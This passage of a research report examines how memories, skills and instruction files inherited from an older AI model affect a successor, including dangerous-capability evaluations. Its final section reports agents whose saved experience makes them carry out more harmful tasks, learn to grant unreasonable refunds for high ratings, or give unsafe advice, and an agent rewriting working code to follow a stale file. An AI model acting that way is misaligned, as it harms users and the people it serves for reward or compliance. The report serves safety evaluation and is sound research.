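| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5 | 14.6 | 26.9 | +84.5% |
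| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 41.3 | 33.8 | −18.1% |

Qwen's 84.5% gain is large mainly because Qwen started so low. In points, Qwen gained 12.3 and Gemini gained 11.7, so the interaction for a swap from Gemini to Qwen is close to zero. For a swap from Gemini to DeepSeek, it is about −19 points. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that the guides suit a strong player. For example, the guide to one late enemy recommends an all-out attack that ends the fight in exactly three rounds, and a player that miscalculates the damage could easily die attempting it.

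Five games per condition are also too few to be sure that either change is real. With the memory, the 95% interval for Qwen's score runs from 13.8 to 41.9 and DeepSeek's from 21.7 to 45.9, and each includes that model's score without the memory. Neither model won a game in either condition. The runs with memory also used a somewhat different prompt, and people had written the starting versions of the strategy guides. Gemini won six of ten games with those guides alone and six with its own game summaries added, so it isn't clear that the part Gemini wrote helped even Gemini. Qwen and DeepSeek didn't build memories of their own, so there is no way to calculate retained performance.

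None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability. An agent trying to break into a network has to remember passwords, machine names and failed attempts, and the results on factual recall suggest that a new model could use such records if the old one kept them accurately. The agent also has to make a long series of good decisions, and the most relevant evidence on that comes from a handful of card games. More experiments have tested saved procedures and scripts, which an agent can reuse directly.

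## What happens when a stronger model uses skills that a weaker one wrote?

The stronger model usually does better than it would with no skills, but not as well as with skills it wrote itself. The gain can be very large, even on tasks it seems almost unable to do without the skills. In a few cases, though, the weaker model's skills make it perform much worse.

The hospital-records experiment by Moll and colleagues, the real example used for the two formulas, shows the large gain, the shortfall, and what can go into building a good library.

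### How GRASP decides what to save

GRASP starts with an empty library. A model attempts a batch of 48 practice tasks, and a classifier groups the failures by cause, such as leaving out a required date filter. The same model then proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. To test an edit, GRASP reruns the model on up to 36 earlier practice tasks, once with the edited library and once with the current one. The model had previously failed half of these tasks and passed the other half.

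Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that the model now passes, and R the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts with the current library. GRASP accepts an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The edit has to fix more tasks than it breaks, and it can't increase the number of broken tasks. An edit that fixes five more tasks than the current library but breaks two more is rejected, despite a net gain of three. If several edits qualify, GRASP keeps the best. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it kept an edit in 64% of batches and rejected every candidate in the rest. The finished libraries had about five skills each.

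Moll and colleagues then froze the libraries and gave them to other models. They had left two of the ten task types out of practice, and these are the unfamiliar types in the table. The familiar tasks are new examples of the other eight types.

| Tasks | Library written by | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | no library | 40.6 ± 3.9% | 54.2 ± 1.5% | 45.1 ± 1.1% |
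| Familiar | gpt-oss-120b | 88.8 ± 5.8% | 79.7 ± 7.8% | 72.4 ± 15.8% |
| Familiar | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6 ± 8.3% | 71.4 ± 1.8% | 69.3 ± 6.5% |
| Familiar | GPT-5.4 | 76.0 ± 7.7% | 76.6 ± 10.9% | 85.4 ± 10.4% |
| Unfamiliar | no library | 8.7 ± 3.2% | 18.1 ± 3.5% | 1.7 ± 1.6% |
| Unfamiliar | gpt-oss-120b | 56.3 ± 14.5% | 36.1 ± 14.0% | 51.7 ± 2.9% |
| Unfamiliar | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.8 ± 31.9% | 41.7 ± 20.9% | 58.9 ± 37.5% |
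| Unfamiliar | GPT-5.4 | 77.8 ± 1.0% | 71.1 ± 1.9% | 80.6 ± 6.7% |

The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. The transfer scores average three runs each, while gpt-oss's scores with its own library average five.

On the unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.4 scores 1.7% without skills, 51.7% with gpt-oss's library and 80.6% with its own. Both increases are too large to be explained by variation between runs. From an empty-state test alone, we would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could hardly do these tasks, when it mostly needed to learn how the records system worked.

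A tester could have predicted GPT-5.4's score of 51.7% with the old library to within 3 points without running that test. The library raises gpt-oss's score from 8.7% to 56.3%, a gain of 47.6 points. GPT-5.4 starts 7 points lower, at 1.7%, so the same gain would bring it to 49.3%. The old model's score with its own skills was therefore a far better warning of the result than the new model's score without any.

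On the familiar tasks, however, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of gpt-oss when neither has skills, but 16 points behind when both use gpt-oss's library. GPT-5.4's score with that library varies so much between runs that the true deficit could be small. If the deficit is real, a ceiling on the scores can't explain it, because GPT-5.4 scores much higher with its own library.

A more likely explanation is that GRASP kept the edits that corrected the writer's own mistakes. Swapping libraries on the familiar tasks lowers the scores of GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss by about 13 points each, as you would expect if each library suited its writer. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, since it does better with either of the other libraries than with its own.

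It's also unclear how much stronger GPT-5.4 was in this experiment. Moll and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting, both to write skills and to use them. Without skills, it scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on familiar tasks and lower on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that weaker models' libraries are consistently worse for stronger models than the ones those models write themselves. That holds for GPT-5.4, but Gemini, which has the best scores without skills, gains more from gpt-oss's library than from its own on familiar tasks.

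### Upgrades within one company

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) tested several pairs of models, including one that comes closer to a typical upgrade. In its method, a model practises a type of task and keeps a wiki of what went wrong and what worked. It then proposes skills based on the wiki, and the method keeps a skill only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. The study ran this process three times for each model on each of five types of work.

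Their results fill all five cells of the upgrade comparison for a move from Qwen-3.5-4B to the larger and newer Qwen-3.6-27B:

| Type of work | 4B, no skills | 4B, own skills | 27B, no skills | 27B, 4B's skills | 27B, own skills | Upgrade interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.1% | 49.7% | 33.9% | 62.6% | 61.9% | +8.1 points |
| Web search | 32.5% | 39.4% | 27.5% | 41.6% | 41.6% | +7.2 points |
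| Spreadsheets | 14.6% | 21.1% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | −6.7 points |
| Office documents | 30.2% | 28.5% | 42.1% | 52.9% | 53.7% | +12.5 points |
| Simulated household chores | 24.4% | 53.7% | 52.8% | 72.1% | 77.6% | −10.0 points |

On average, the larger model scores 39.4% with no skills, 54.0% with the smaller model's skills and 63.3% with its own. On mathematics, web search and office documents, its scores with the two sets of skills are within a point of each other. On spreadsheets, the smaller model's skills don't improve its score, but its own can double it. A developer who looked only at the average scores, or at the average interaction of about +2 points, would miss these differences between tasks.

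The old model's results are a worse guide here than they were with the hospital records. The office-document skills that the smaller model wrote slightly lowered its own score, so a team might reasonably have thrown them away. The same skills raised the larger model's score by almost 11 points.

Tang and colleagues also gave the smaller model's skills to Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Including Qwen-3.6-27B, there were 20 combinations of reader and type of work, and the skills raised the score in 15 of them. In 19 of the combinations, the reader also had skills of its own. Compared with those, the smaller model's skills did better in 5, tied in 1 and did worse in 13. The two serious drops were on spreadsheets, where Gemma fell from 48.3% to 37.1% and Gemini from 50.5% to 18.1%.

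In another same-company example, *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn records of successful tasks into a small library of Python functions, then gave the library, unchanged, to two versions of GPT-5. The tasks came from ALFWorld, the same set of simulated household chores that Tang and colleagues used, and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

| Model | ALFWorld, no skills | ALFWorld, GPT-4o's skills | WebArena, no skills | WebArena, GPT-4o's skills |
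|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

The newer models gain more from GPT-4o's skills than GPT-4o does on ALFWorld, but only because GPT-4o had less than four points left to gain. On WebArena, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, GPT-5-chat gains about as much as GPT-4o, and GPT-5-mini gains less. With 406 WebArena tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. The newer models didn't write their own skill libraries, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o's skills held them back.

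A ceiling effect also distorts one of Tang and colleagues' comparisons. Gemini-3.5-Flash already completed 85.9% of the household chores without skills, so its interaction of −28 points with the smallest Qwen's skills comes mostly from the test being too easy for it.

### Why some skills help and others don't

Facts about a system seem to transfer best. The tasks in the hospital-records test identify patients by a medical record number, but most requests to the system need a different internal ID. One of the skills GPT-5.4 wrote is to search for the record number first, then use the internal ID from the result in later requests. Other skills in the GRASP libraries cover the time zone that every date must include, or the need to query the records before answering. A much weaker model can follow these rules once they are written down, even though a very capable one couldn't work them out in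 advance.

This would explain why the libraries help so much on types of task that the model that wrote them never practised. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because when Moll and colleagues checked 106 libraries against the test answers, the only matches were a few general medical constants, such as the normal range for potassium.

Workarounds that a model writes for its own weaknesses transfer badly to a stronger model. The smallest Qwen model wrote spreadsheet skills that recommended single-line Python commands and special rules for converting text. This advice helped it avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing the longer scripts it would normally use. The skills also split checking into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes ran out of turns before finishing the task.

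A model can also write a good procedure that it can't carry out reliably. Tang and colleagues explain the office-document results this way. The smallest Qwen wrote sensible steps for searching long documents, but then got lost in the text and went back to its usual way of reading. Qwen-3.6-27B followed the steps. In an inability argument, an old model's failure with its own skills is therefore poor evidence that the skills are harmless, because the new model may have the ability that the old one lacked.

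If execution were usually the bottleneck, stronger models would gain more from the same skills. Within the Qwen family they do on average, though not on every task. Skills written by Qwen-3.6-27B add an average of 16.6 points for the 4B model, 22.1 for the 9B model and 23.9 for the 27B model. Much of this increase with model size comes from spreadsheet tasks, where the gains are 18.4, 26.2 and 40.9 points. On household chores, the 27B model gains the least.

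The pattern disappears across a wider range of models. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same two sets of skills for workplace tasks, one written by people and one by a model. The better set raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with using no skills, and raised the small Gemma 4 E4B's by 4.6. Among four Qwen models, the second smallest gained the most. But each model had a single attempt and no tools, so a long procedure had little opportunity to go wrong.

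Skills can also fail because the tools have changed. The GRASP library that gpt-oss wrote for the first hospital-records test raised its score on a second version of the test from 61.1% to 78.1%, slightly more than a library written for that version did. On a third hospital test, which expects requests in a different format, the same library lowered gpt-oss's score from 51.5% to 47.2%. The drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but libraries from two other tests also lowered the score. Because gpt-oss both wrote and used all of these skills, a mismatch between models can't explain the drops. When an upgrade brings a new harness with different tools, testers could easily mistake this kind of failure for a poor match between the new model and the old skills.

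A change in the work can have a similar effect. Belikova and colleagues refined a skill for handling PDF files separately on project managers' tasks and on data scientists' tasks. Each version improved results in the job it was refined for, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but swapping the two versions lowered results by between 4.8 and 7.5 points.

### The writer and the experience

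A skill depends on both the model that wrote it and the experience that model drew on. In GRASP and WikiSkill, the same model generates the experience and writes the skills, so their results can't separate the two effects. Belikova and colleagues collected records of several models at work and had separate agents turn them into better skills. These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

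Skills based on the records of several models reached 73.1% on test tasks. Skills based on one model's records reached between 36.0% and 59.4%, and weaker models' records tended to produce better skills. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts are more informative. For example, if a model fails to open a file and then finds another way, its record shows a problem to avoid, which a flawless record would not include.

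The weak models in this result supplied only the experience, so it doesn't show that weak models write better skills. The closest equivalent for an upgrade is to have a capable model rewrite the skill library from the old model's transcripts, if the company kept them. Adding the new model's own attempts might help further.

In another of their experiments, four different writers improved skills for slide presentations and spreadsheets, first with one practice task and then with up to five. The model using the skills was always gpt-oss-120b. More practice tasks raised the scores for every writer, by 18 to 31 points on presentations and 6 to 17 on spreadsheets. The choice of writer mattered less. With the larger set of tasks, spreadsheet skills written by gpt-oss-120b with a simple script scored 68.1%, compared with 68.2% for those written by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, though its presentation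 skills scored 8 points lower. Each score is based on only three test tasks, so the rankings of the writers are not reliable. The benefit of more practice tasks is more convincing because it appeared in all eight comparisons.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the model writing the skills matters more than the model using them. Its skills are short programs that combine several tool calls, such as fetching a list of changes to a code project and working out who made them. Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each wrote a set of skills, and each then used all four sets on eight hard tasks. With Claude's skills, every model completed all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for). With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

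But MiniMax was a capable model in this study. Without skills, it completed 93% of the full set of 126 tasks, compared with 94% for Claude and 86% for Gemini, and it used fewer tokens than any other model. Doing a task well and writing good reusable code for it are evidently different abilities, so a developer can't judge an old library by how capable the model that wrote it was.

One pairing in this study does look like an upgrade to a model that makes better use of the skills. Claude used 69% fewer tokens with Gemini's skills, while Gemini used only 15% fewer with them. This is partly because Claude normally used about twice as many tokens as Gemini, so it had more to save. The models also seem to have written their skills on the same eight tasks that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison, which would make reuse easier than on new tasks.

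A comparison of how much two models benefit from memory may not measure inheritance. Anthropic says that file-based memory helped Fable 5 three times more than it helped Opus 4.8 in the game Slay the Spire. That would measure what Fable 5 gains from old state only if Opus 4.8 had written the notes that Fable 5 used. If each model kept its own notes, as agents with this kind of memory normally do, Fable 5 may have written better notes, used them better, or both. The result would then combine two of the own-state scores and leave out the inherited-state score.

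### Checking skills before saving them

The libraries in these studies are probably better than most of what a new model inherits, because the researchers' methods tested or filtered the skills. Without testing or filtering, a library can fail to help even the model that wrote it. When Moll and colleagues had GRASP apply one untested edit after each batch, gpt-oss scored 40.1% on familiar tasks, about the same as with no skills. Applying up to four untested edits per batch gave 63.5%, still far below the 88.8% with testing.

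Guo and colleagues got a worse result in one version of their experiment, where GPT-4o saved skills from each successful task separately, without merging the ones that did similar things. It ended up with 43 overlapping skills and completed 53.0% of the household chores, compared with 96.3% when it had no skills. In a real upgrade, the new model may well inherit a library like this, built up over a year by an agent that saved whatever had just worked.

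Testing skills doesn't guarantee that they will work on unfamiliar tasks. Moll and colleagues added GRASP's test to five other methods of learning from experience. All five improved on familiar tasks, but their scores on unfamiliar ones hardly changed. GRASP also keeps its libraries small and lets the model rewrite or delete old skills, which may matter as much as the test. When the researchers passed on libraries that GPT-5.4 had built with the five other methods, no reader scored above 35% on unfamiliar tasks. However, GPT-5.4 itself had scored below 17% with those libraries, so they contained little worth passing on.

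In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes a skill, tries it, and revises it up to three times using the results. On a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 36.1% without skills, 39.5% with unrevised skills and 61.6% with revised ones. Some of the gain from revision comes from having more attempts, because the method revises each skill on the same task used for scoring. The skill might help less on a new task or when a different model uses it.

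GRASP's test also uses the old model. It shows that an edit helped the model that wrote it, but GPT-5.4's 72.4% on familiar tasks suggests that this doesn't guarantee the edit will help a new model. A developer could address this by repeating the test with the new model after an upgrade. For a library of five skills, the new model could run 36 tasks with the full library, then repeat them five times, each time with a different skill removed. That takes 216 task runs, somewhat more than the 170 or so that GRASP uses on average to judge one batch of edits. Moll and colleagues didn't try this, so it's unknown how much of the lost performance it would recover.

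Skills are easiest to check when success is easy to recognize, and GRASP's results vary accordingly. It raised gpt-oss's score by 28 points on household chores, where the goal is clear and similar tasks recur, but by only about 1 point on open-ended work with an operating system. Hacking combines both kinds of work. It is easy to check whether a script gave access to a machine, so an agent could build up a well-tested set of such scripts, but decisions about where to look next are harder to turn into a skill. None of the experiments here measured hacking, but they give little reason to assume that a new model couldn't use its predecessor's scripts.

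### From a stronger model to a weaker one

Skills pass in the other direction when a product falls back to an older or cheaper model, and the results are also mixed. GPT-5.4's library raises gpt-oss's score on unfamiliar hospital tasks to 77.8%, from 56.3% with its own library, but lowers its score on familiar ones from 88.8% to 76.0%. GPT-4o's functions raised the small Qwen3.5-9B's score on household chores from 54.5% to 98.5%, probably because code can carry out many of the steps that the model would otherwise get wrong. Written procedures leave more for the model to work out, and Qwen-3.6-27B's office-document skills cut the smallest Qwen's score from 30.2% to 25.4%. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong model fills in steps that a skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before editing it and checking the result afterwards, while a weak model skips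 them. Its method compares the two models' attempts at the same tasks and adds the missing steps to the skill. The more explicit skills improved the weaker models' results without retraining, and the strong model's results too.

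## When do old instructions make a new model worse?

Old instructions can make a new model perform worse if they correct a weakness it doesn't have, conflict with other guidance, trigger a new safeguard or describe a project that has since changed. In tests of coding agents, the harm is usually wasted effort. A few do much more harm, though, and a tester who misses them could badly underestimate the new model.

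### Rules that correct an older model

Anthropic warns that older skills can make Fable 5's output worse because they are often "too prescriptive." It advises developers to consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them.

Suppose an old model often reported a job as finished without checking it, so a team added a rule to verify every step. A newer model that already checks its work will probably follow the rule and check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes this problem with Opus 5 and recommends deleting such rules rather than rewording them. Similarly, Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, so an old rule against lists and bold text can remove structure that an answer needs.

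Old instructions may also be too forceful for a newer model. Developers used to write things like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because models often didn't use their tools when they should have. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, so this wording may make them use the tool when they don't need it.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found that GPT-4o solved more grade-school maths problems when its prompt included strict rules, while GPT-5 solved fewer. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. The other added strict rules, such as using only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 without them. GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems with the rules and 96.4% without them, a drop Khan attributes to the model reading the rules too literally. GPT-5's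 loss is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4o's gain was only four problems, so it is less certain that the rules helped the older model.

Many outdated rules probably just stop mattering. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) presents a tool that turns a developer's repeated corrections into skills and rules, and keeps those that help in tests. One set, built with Claude Haiku 4.5, raised that model's score by 66.7 points on tasks with unusual conventions, such as always getting the time from the project's own clock module. The same set added only 5.6 points for Sonnet 5 (95% interval −2.8 to 13.9), which already followed most of the conventions. The upgrade interaction, the change in the set's benefit between the two models, is therefore about −61 points, even though the set didn't lower Sonnet 5's score. When Giampieri retested the set's four items after the upgrade, the tool marked two as removable.

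Rules seem to keep their value when a model can't work them out for itself. *RubricRefine* (2026) reports that removing rules about which tool to choose lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.158 but the stronger GPT-4o's by only 0.012. Removing rules about the exact form of each tool call hurt both models. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that older and newer generations of the same model family gain similarly from an added rule. But it measures whether models follow the rule, so a model that obeyed a useless rule would still score well.

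Prompts tuned to one model have mixed effects on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped such prompts among 11 models, which lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one model's prompt improved all seven other models, but the prompt that helped its own model most made five others worse. This resembles the GRASP result, where a weaker model's library worked less well for GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.4's own library did.

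### What Anthropic removed from Claude Code

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the company writes for the agent. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic says the rule kept older models from writing many incorrect comments, but it was wrong for complex code that needed explaining. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

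This is good evidence that the newest models can do without much of the general advice in the old prompt. But Anthropic gives no scores, so it's unclear how small a loss its tests could have detected. It also moved some material instead of deleting it, such as the advice on code review, which is now in a skill that Claude opens when necessary. Anthropic also doesn't report how an older model performs with the short prompt, so some of the deleted text may never have been useful.

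The result is even weaker evidence about users' own files, which often contain facts that no model could guess. Anthropic recommends that CLAUDE.md focus on what is unusual about the project and leave out what Claude can learn from the code. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that the model does even better when users follow established practices, such as giving it context and skills. Some strict procedures are also worth keeping. Anthropic's guide to writing skills recommends an exact script for a database migration, where only one sequence of steps is safe, and looser guidance for a code review.

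Claude Code now has a /doctor command that helps users trim their skills and CLAUDE.md files. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a similar cleanup, in which Fable 5 reviewed one user's 166 instruction files and flagged rules written for weaker models, such as an instruction to restate the plan before acting. The user says deleting them improved the output, though this is only an anecdote. The article suggests keeping an instruction if you would give it to a strong new employee on their first day. By that test, you would keep "Never publish without my approval" and delete an order to reread the style guide before every paragraph.

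### Conflicts and refusals

Old instructions can also clash with newer ones. In transcripts of its own staff's work, Anthropic found requests that contained both a ban on comments and an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate. The system prompt, the skills and the user's request had each added guidance separately. Claude can usually tell what the user wants, but it has to think harder. An upgrade could create such a conflict without anyone editing a file, for instance if a user's CLAUDE.md still bans comments and the new system prompt tells Claude to match heavily commented code.

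An old instruction can also trigger a safeguard that didn't exist when someone wrote it. Many older prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning because this used to improve the answer. Fable 5 has a classifier that looks for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic warns that a skill telling the model to repeat or explain that reasoning can cause refusals and, if the developer has set up a fallback, send more requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now lists five models that may decline such requests, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

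One sentence in an old skill could therefore send a task to a weaker model. If the tester hasn't set up a fallback, the refusal looks like a failure by Fable 5. With a fallback, the score partly measures Opus 4.8. Neither result shows what Fable 5 could do without that sentence.

### When the project has changed

Some guidance goes out of date because the world changes. If a team moves its tests to another folder, the old path is wrong for every model. Deleting the old path may not be the best fix, because the agent still needs to know where the tests are.

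Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested three real examples. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs with an outdated instruction, a corrected one or none, for a total of 732 runs. One of the instructions was a test command for a folder that the project's developers had since moved. Sonnet's results with it were:

| Test command | Runs that used the old folder | Typical tool calls per run | Bugs fixed |
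|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 40 of 40 | 7.8 | 40 of 40 |
| Corrected | 0 of 40 | 5.8 | 40 of 40 |
| Deleted | 1 of 40 | 7.8 | 40 of 40 |

The outdated command ran no tests, but the harness reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its fix tested nothing. Deleting the command saved Sonnet no work, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. The two-call difference is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both models fixed nearly all the bugs in every condition, so the bugs were too easy to show whether outdated instructions ever cause failure.

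An outdated instruction also matters only if the task gives the agent a reason to use it. Another of the three instructions gave the wrong location for a piece of code, but none of the tasks required that code, and no agent went to that location in 84 runs. A short test could easily miss a harmful instruction because none of its tasks involve it.

Outdated coding conventions can do more harm. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original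 tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the harness presents the file as an instruction, while the agent sees the code only as the output of a tool, which models learn to give less authority. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the code when the two disagree, and the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The added sentence would backfire if a team had just updated the file with a new convention that the code doesn't follow yet, since the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is older.

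### Can agents update old skills?

Agents can do part of the work of updating outdated skills. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared skills for 57 software projects, then gave six agents the code changes from 105 later releases. The agents had to change every line of the skills that a release had made wrong and leave the others alone. The median release made 92 lines wrong.

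The score, called F1, penalizes both missed lines and unnecessary edits:

F1 = 2 × outdated lines changed / (all outdated lines + all lines changed)

Average scores ranged from 29.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 changed the largest share of the outdated lines, 74.6%, but nearly half of its edits were to other lines. MiniMax changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. Telling the agents which files needed work raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

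These agents had an advantage over most agents because they knew that the skills needed updating and had the exact code changes. In the bug-fixing experiment, where nobody asked agents to correct the instruction file, none did in any of the 732 runs. However, models newer than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may update skills better. Duan and colleagues chose releases they knew had made skills outdated, so their study can't show how often this happens. They also didn't check whether the updated skills led to better work.

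### Do instruction files help in the first place?

Even current instruction files make little measurable difference to whether coding agents succeed. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and files generated by the agents' own models lowered it by 2. Neither change was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 23%, partly because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

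Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment used at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200, so it could have missed a substantial effect. In the nearly successful runs that Khatri examined, the agents had made design or coding mistakes that the file could not have prevented.

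Neither study gave the same file to an old model and its successor, so they don't show whether upgrades make files less useful. They do suggest that for ordinary coding, runs with and without the file will often differ little. Files may matter more when a task depends on facts that are hard to discover, as with the hospital-records system.

### What a low score means

An inherited-state test measures the new model and its old guidance together, so a low score may be due to the guidance. For example, Gemini-3.5-Flash did much worse on spreadsheet tasks when it was given skills from the smallest Qwen model. That result matters to a company that plans to keep those skills, but it doesn't show what Gemini can't do, because anyone can delete the skills.

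In the invented hacking example, A's notes could have included a rule to give up after three failed attempts, because A tended to get stuck. B might then have scored 35% with A's state, below the developer's 40% threshold, but 47% once a user removed the rule. To argue that B lacks the ability, the developer therefore needs B's score with everything left in place, its score without the old guidance, and its score with an obviously bad rule corrected. Whether B should make such corrections itself is a separate choice in designing the test.

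Running the old model on the same tasks can help find the cause. Outdated project guidance should usually hurt both models, while guidance that suits only the old model should help the old model (A) and hurt the new one (B), which gives a negative interaction. The comparison isn't conclusive, because two models can react differently to the same outdated line. The own-state baseline can also fail to reveal an outdated project fact. If B builds its notes from the same old sessions, they will contain the same mistake, and retained performance could be close to 1 even though both scores are low.

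To find the responsible instruction, the tester can remove instructions one at a time, as Giampieri's tool does. The tool also records whether each item reached the model. This matters because agents often ignore skills, and the tester learns almost nothing about a skill's instructions by removing it if the model didn't open it. In Giampieri's experiments, the harness offered new skills on every turn in 198 attempts, and the agent never opened one.

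Xu and Wu's added sentence raised the share of Codex's runs that passed all the tests from 78.8% to 100%, with the same model and the same outdated project file.

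## Does inherited state change how safely the new model behaves?

Ordinary saved state can make an agent behave less safely, even if it was written without harmful intent. It can also make an agent safer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that kept the same model throughout, so we usually have to infer how inherited state would affect a new model's safety.

Inherited state may change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do. Suppose a coding agent's notes record that it once skipped a backup to meet a deadline and that the user was delighted. The agent has gained no new ability, but it may be more willing to skip the next backup. A saved permission to delete files could also make it less cautious, and so could a persona, such as a user's standing request for a bold assistant that never hesitates. The agent may also stop asking before it deletes anything if it dropped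 the user's request to do so when condensing its notes.

### Agents that pick up bad habits

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent that learns from its own experience drifts in an unintended, harmful direction. In one experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still failed.

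Another experiment tested whether memories of past actions can lead agents to make unsafe choices. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback they had earned. In one case, reassuring patients had earned better feedback, and the agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories and in none without them. The researchers designed the memories to be tempting, so this doesn't show how often real memories mislead an agent.

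Such a habit can start suddenly. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's behavior was stable until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

Shao and colleagues also gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool, while the second contained a security trap, such as an archive file that might overwrite system files. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these failures, the tool had a flaw, which a new model would inherit unchanged. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check when using it, so a more careful new model might do better.

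Later memory experiments with more models showed the same decline. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models build up experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before on each of three tests. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that each model carried out.

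| Model | No experience | Saved experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains very little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the main cause is that saved experience is nearly all about how to get things done and hardly ever about when to stop.

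Some of the increase in unsafe behavior, however, reflects greater ability. In some cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the experience had only fixed a formatting mistake that used to stop the agent from finishing. These made up 18% to 39% of the safe-to-unsafe cases on simulated household tasks, depending on the model, and at most 17% on web browsing. A safety score can therefore get worse because the agent has become more competent, even if it is no more willing to do harm.

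### Does the risk grow as memory fills up?

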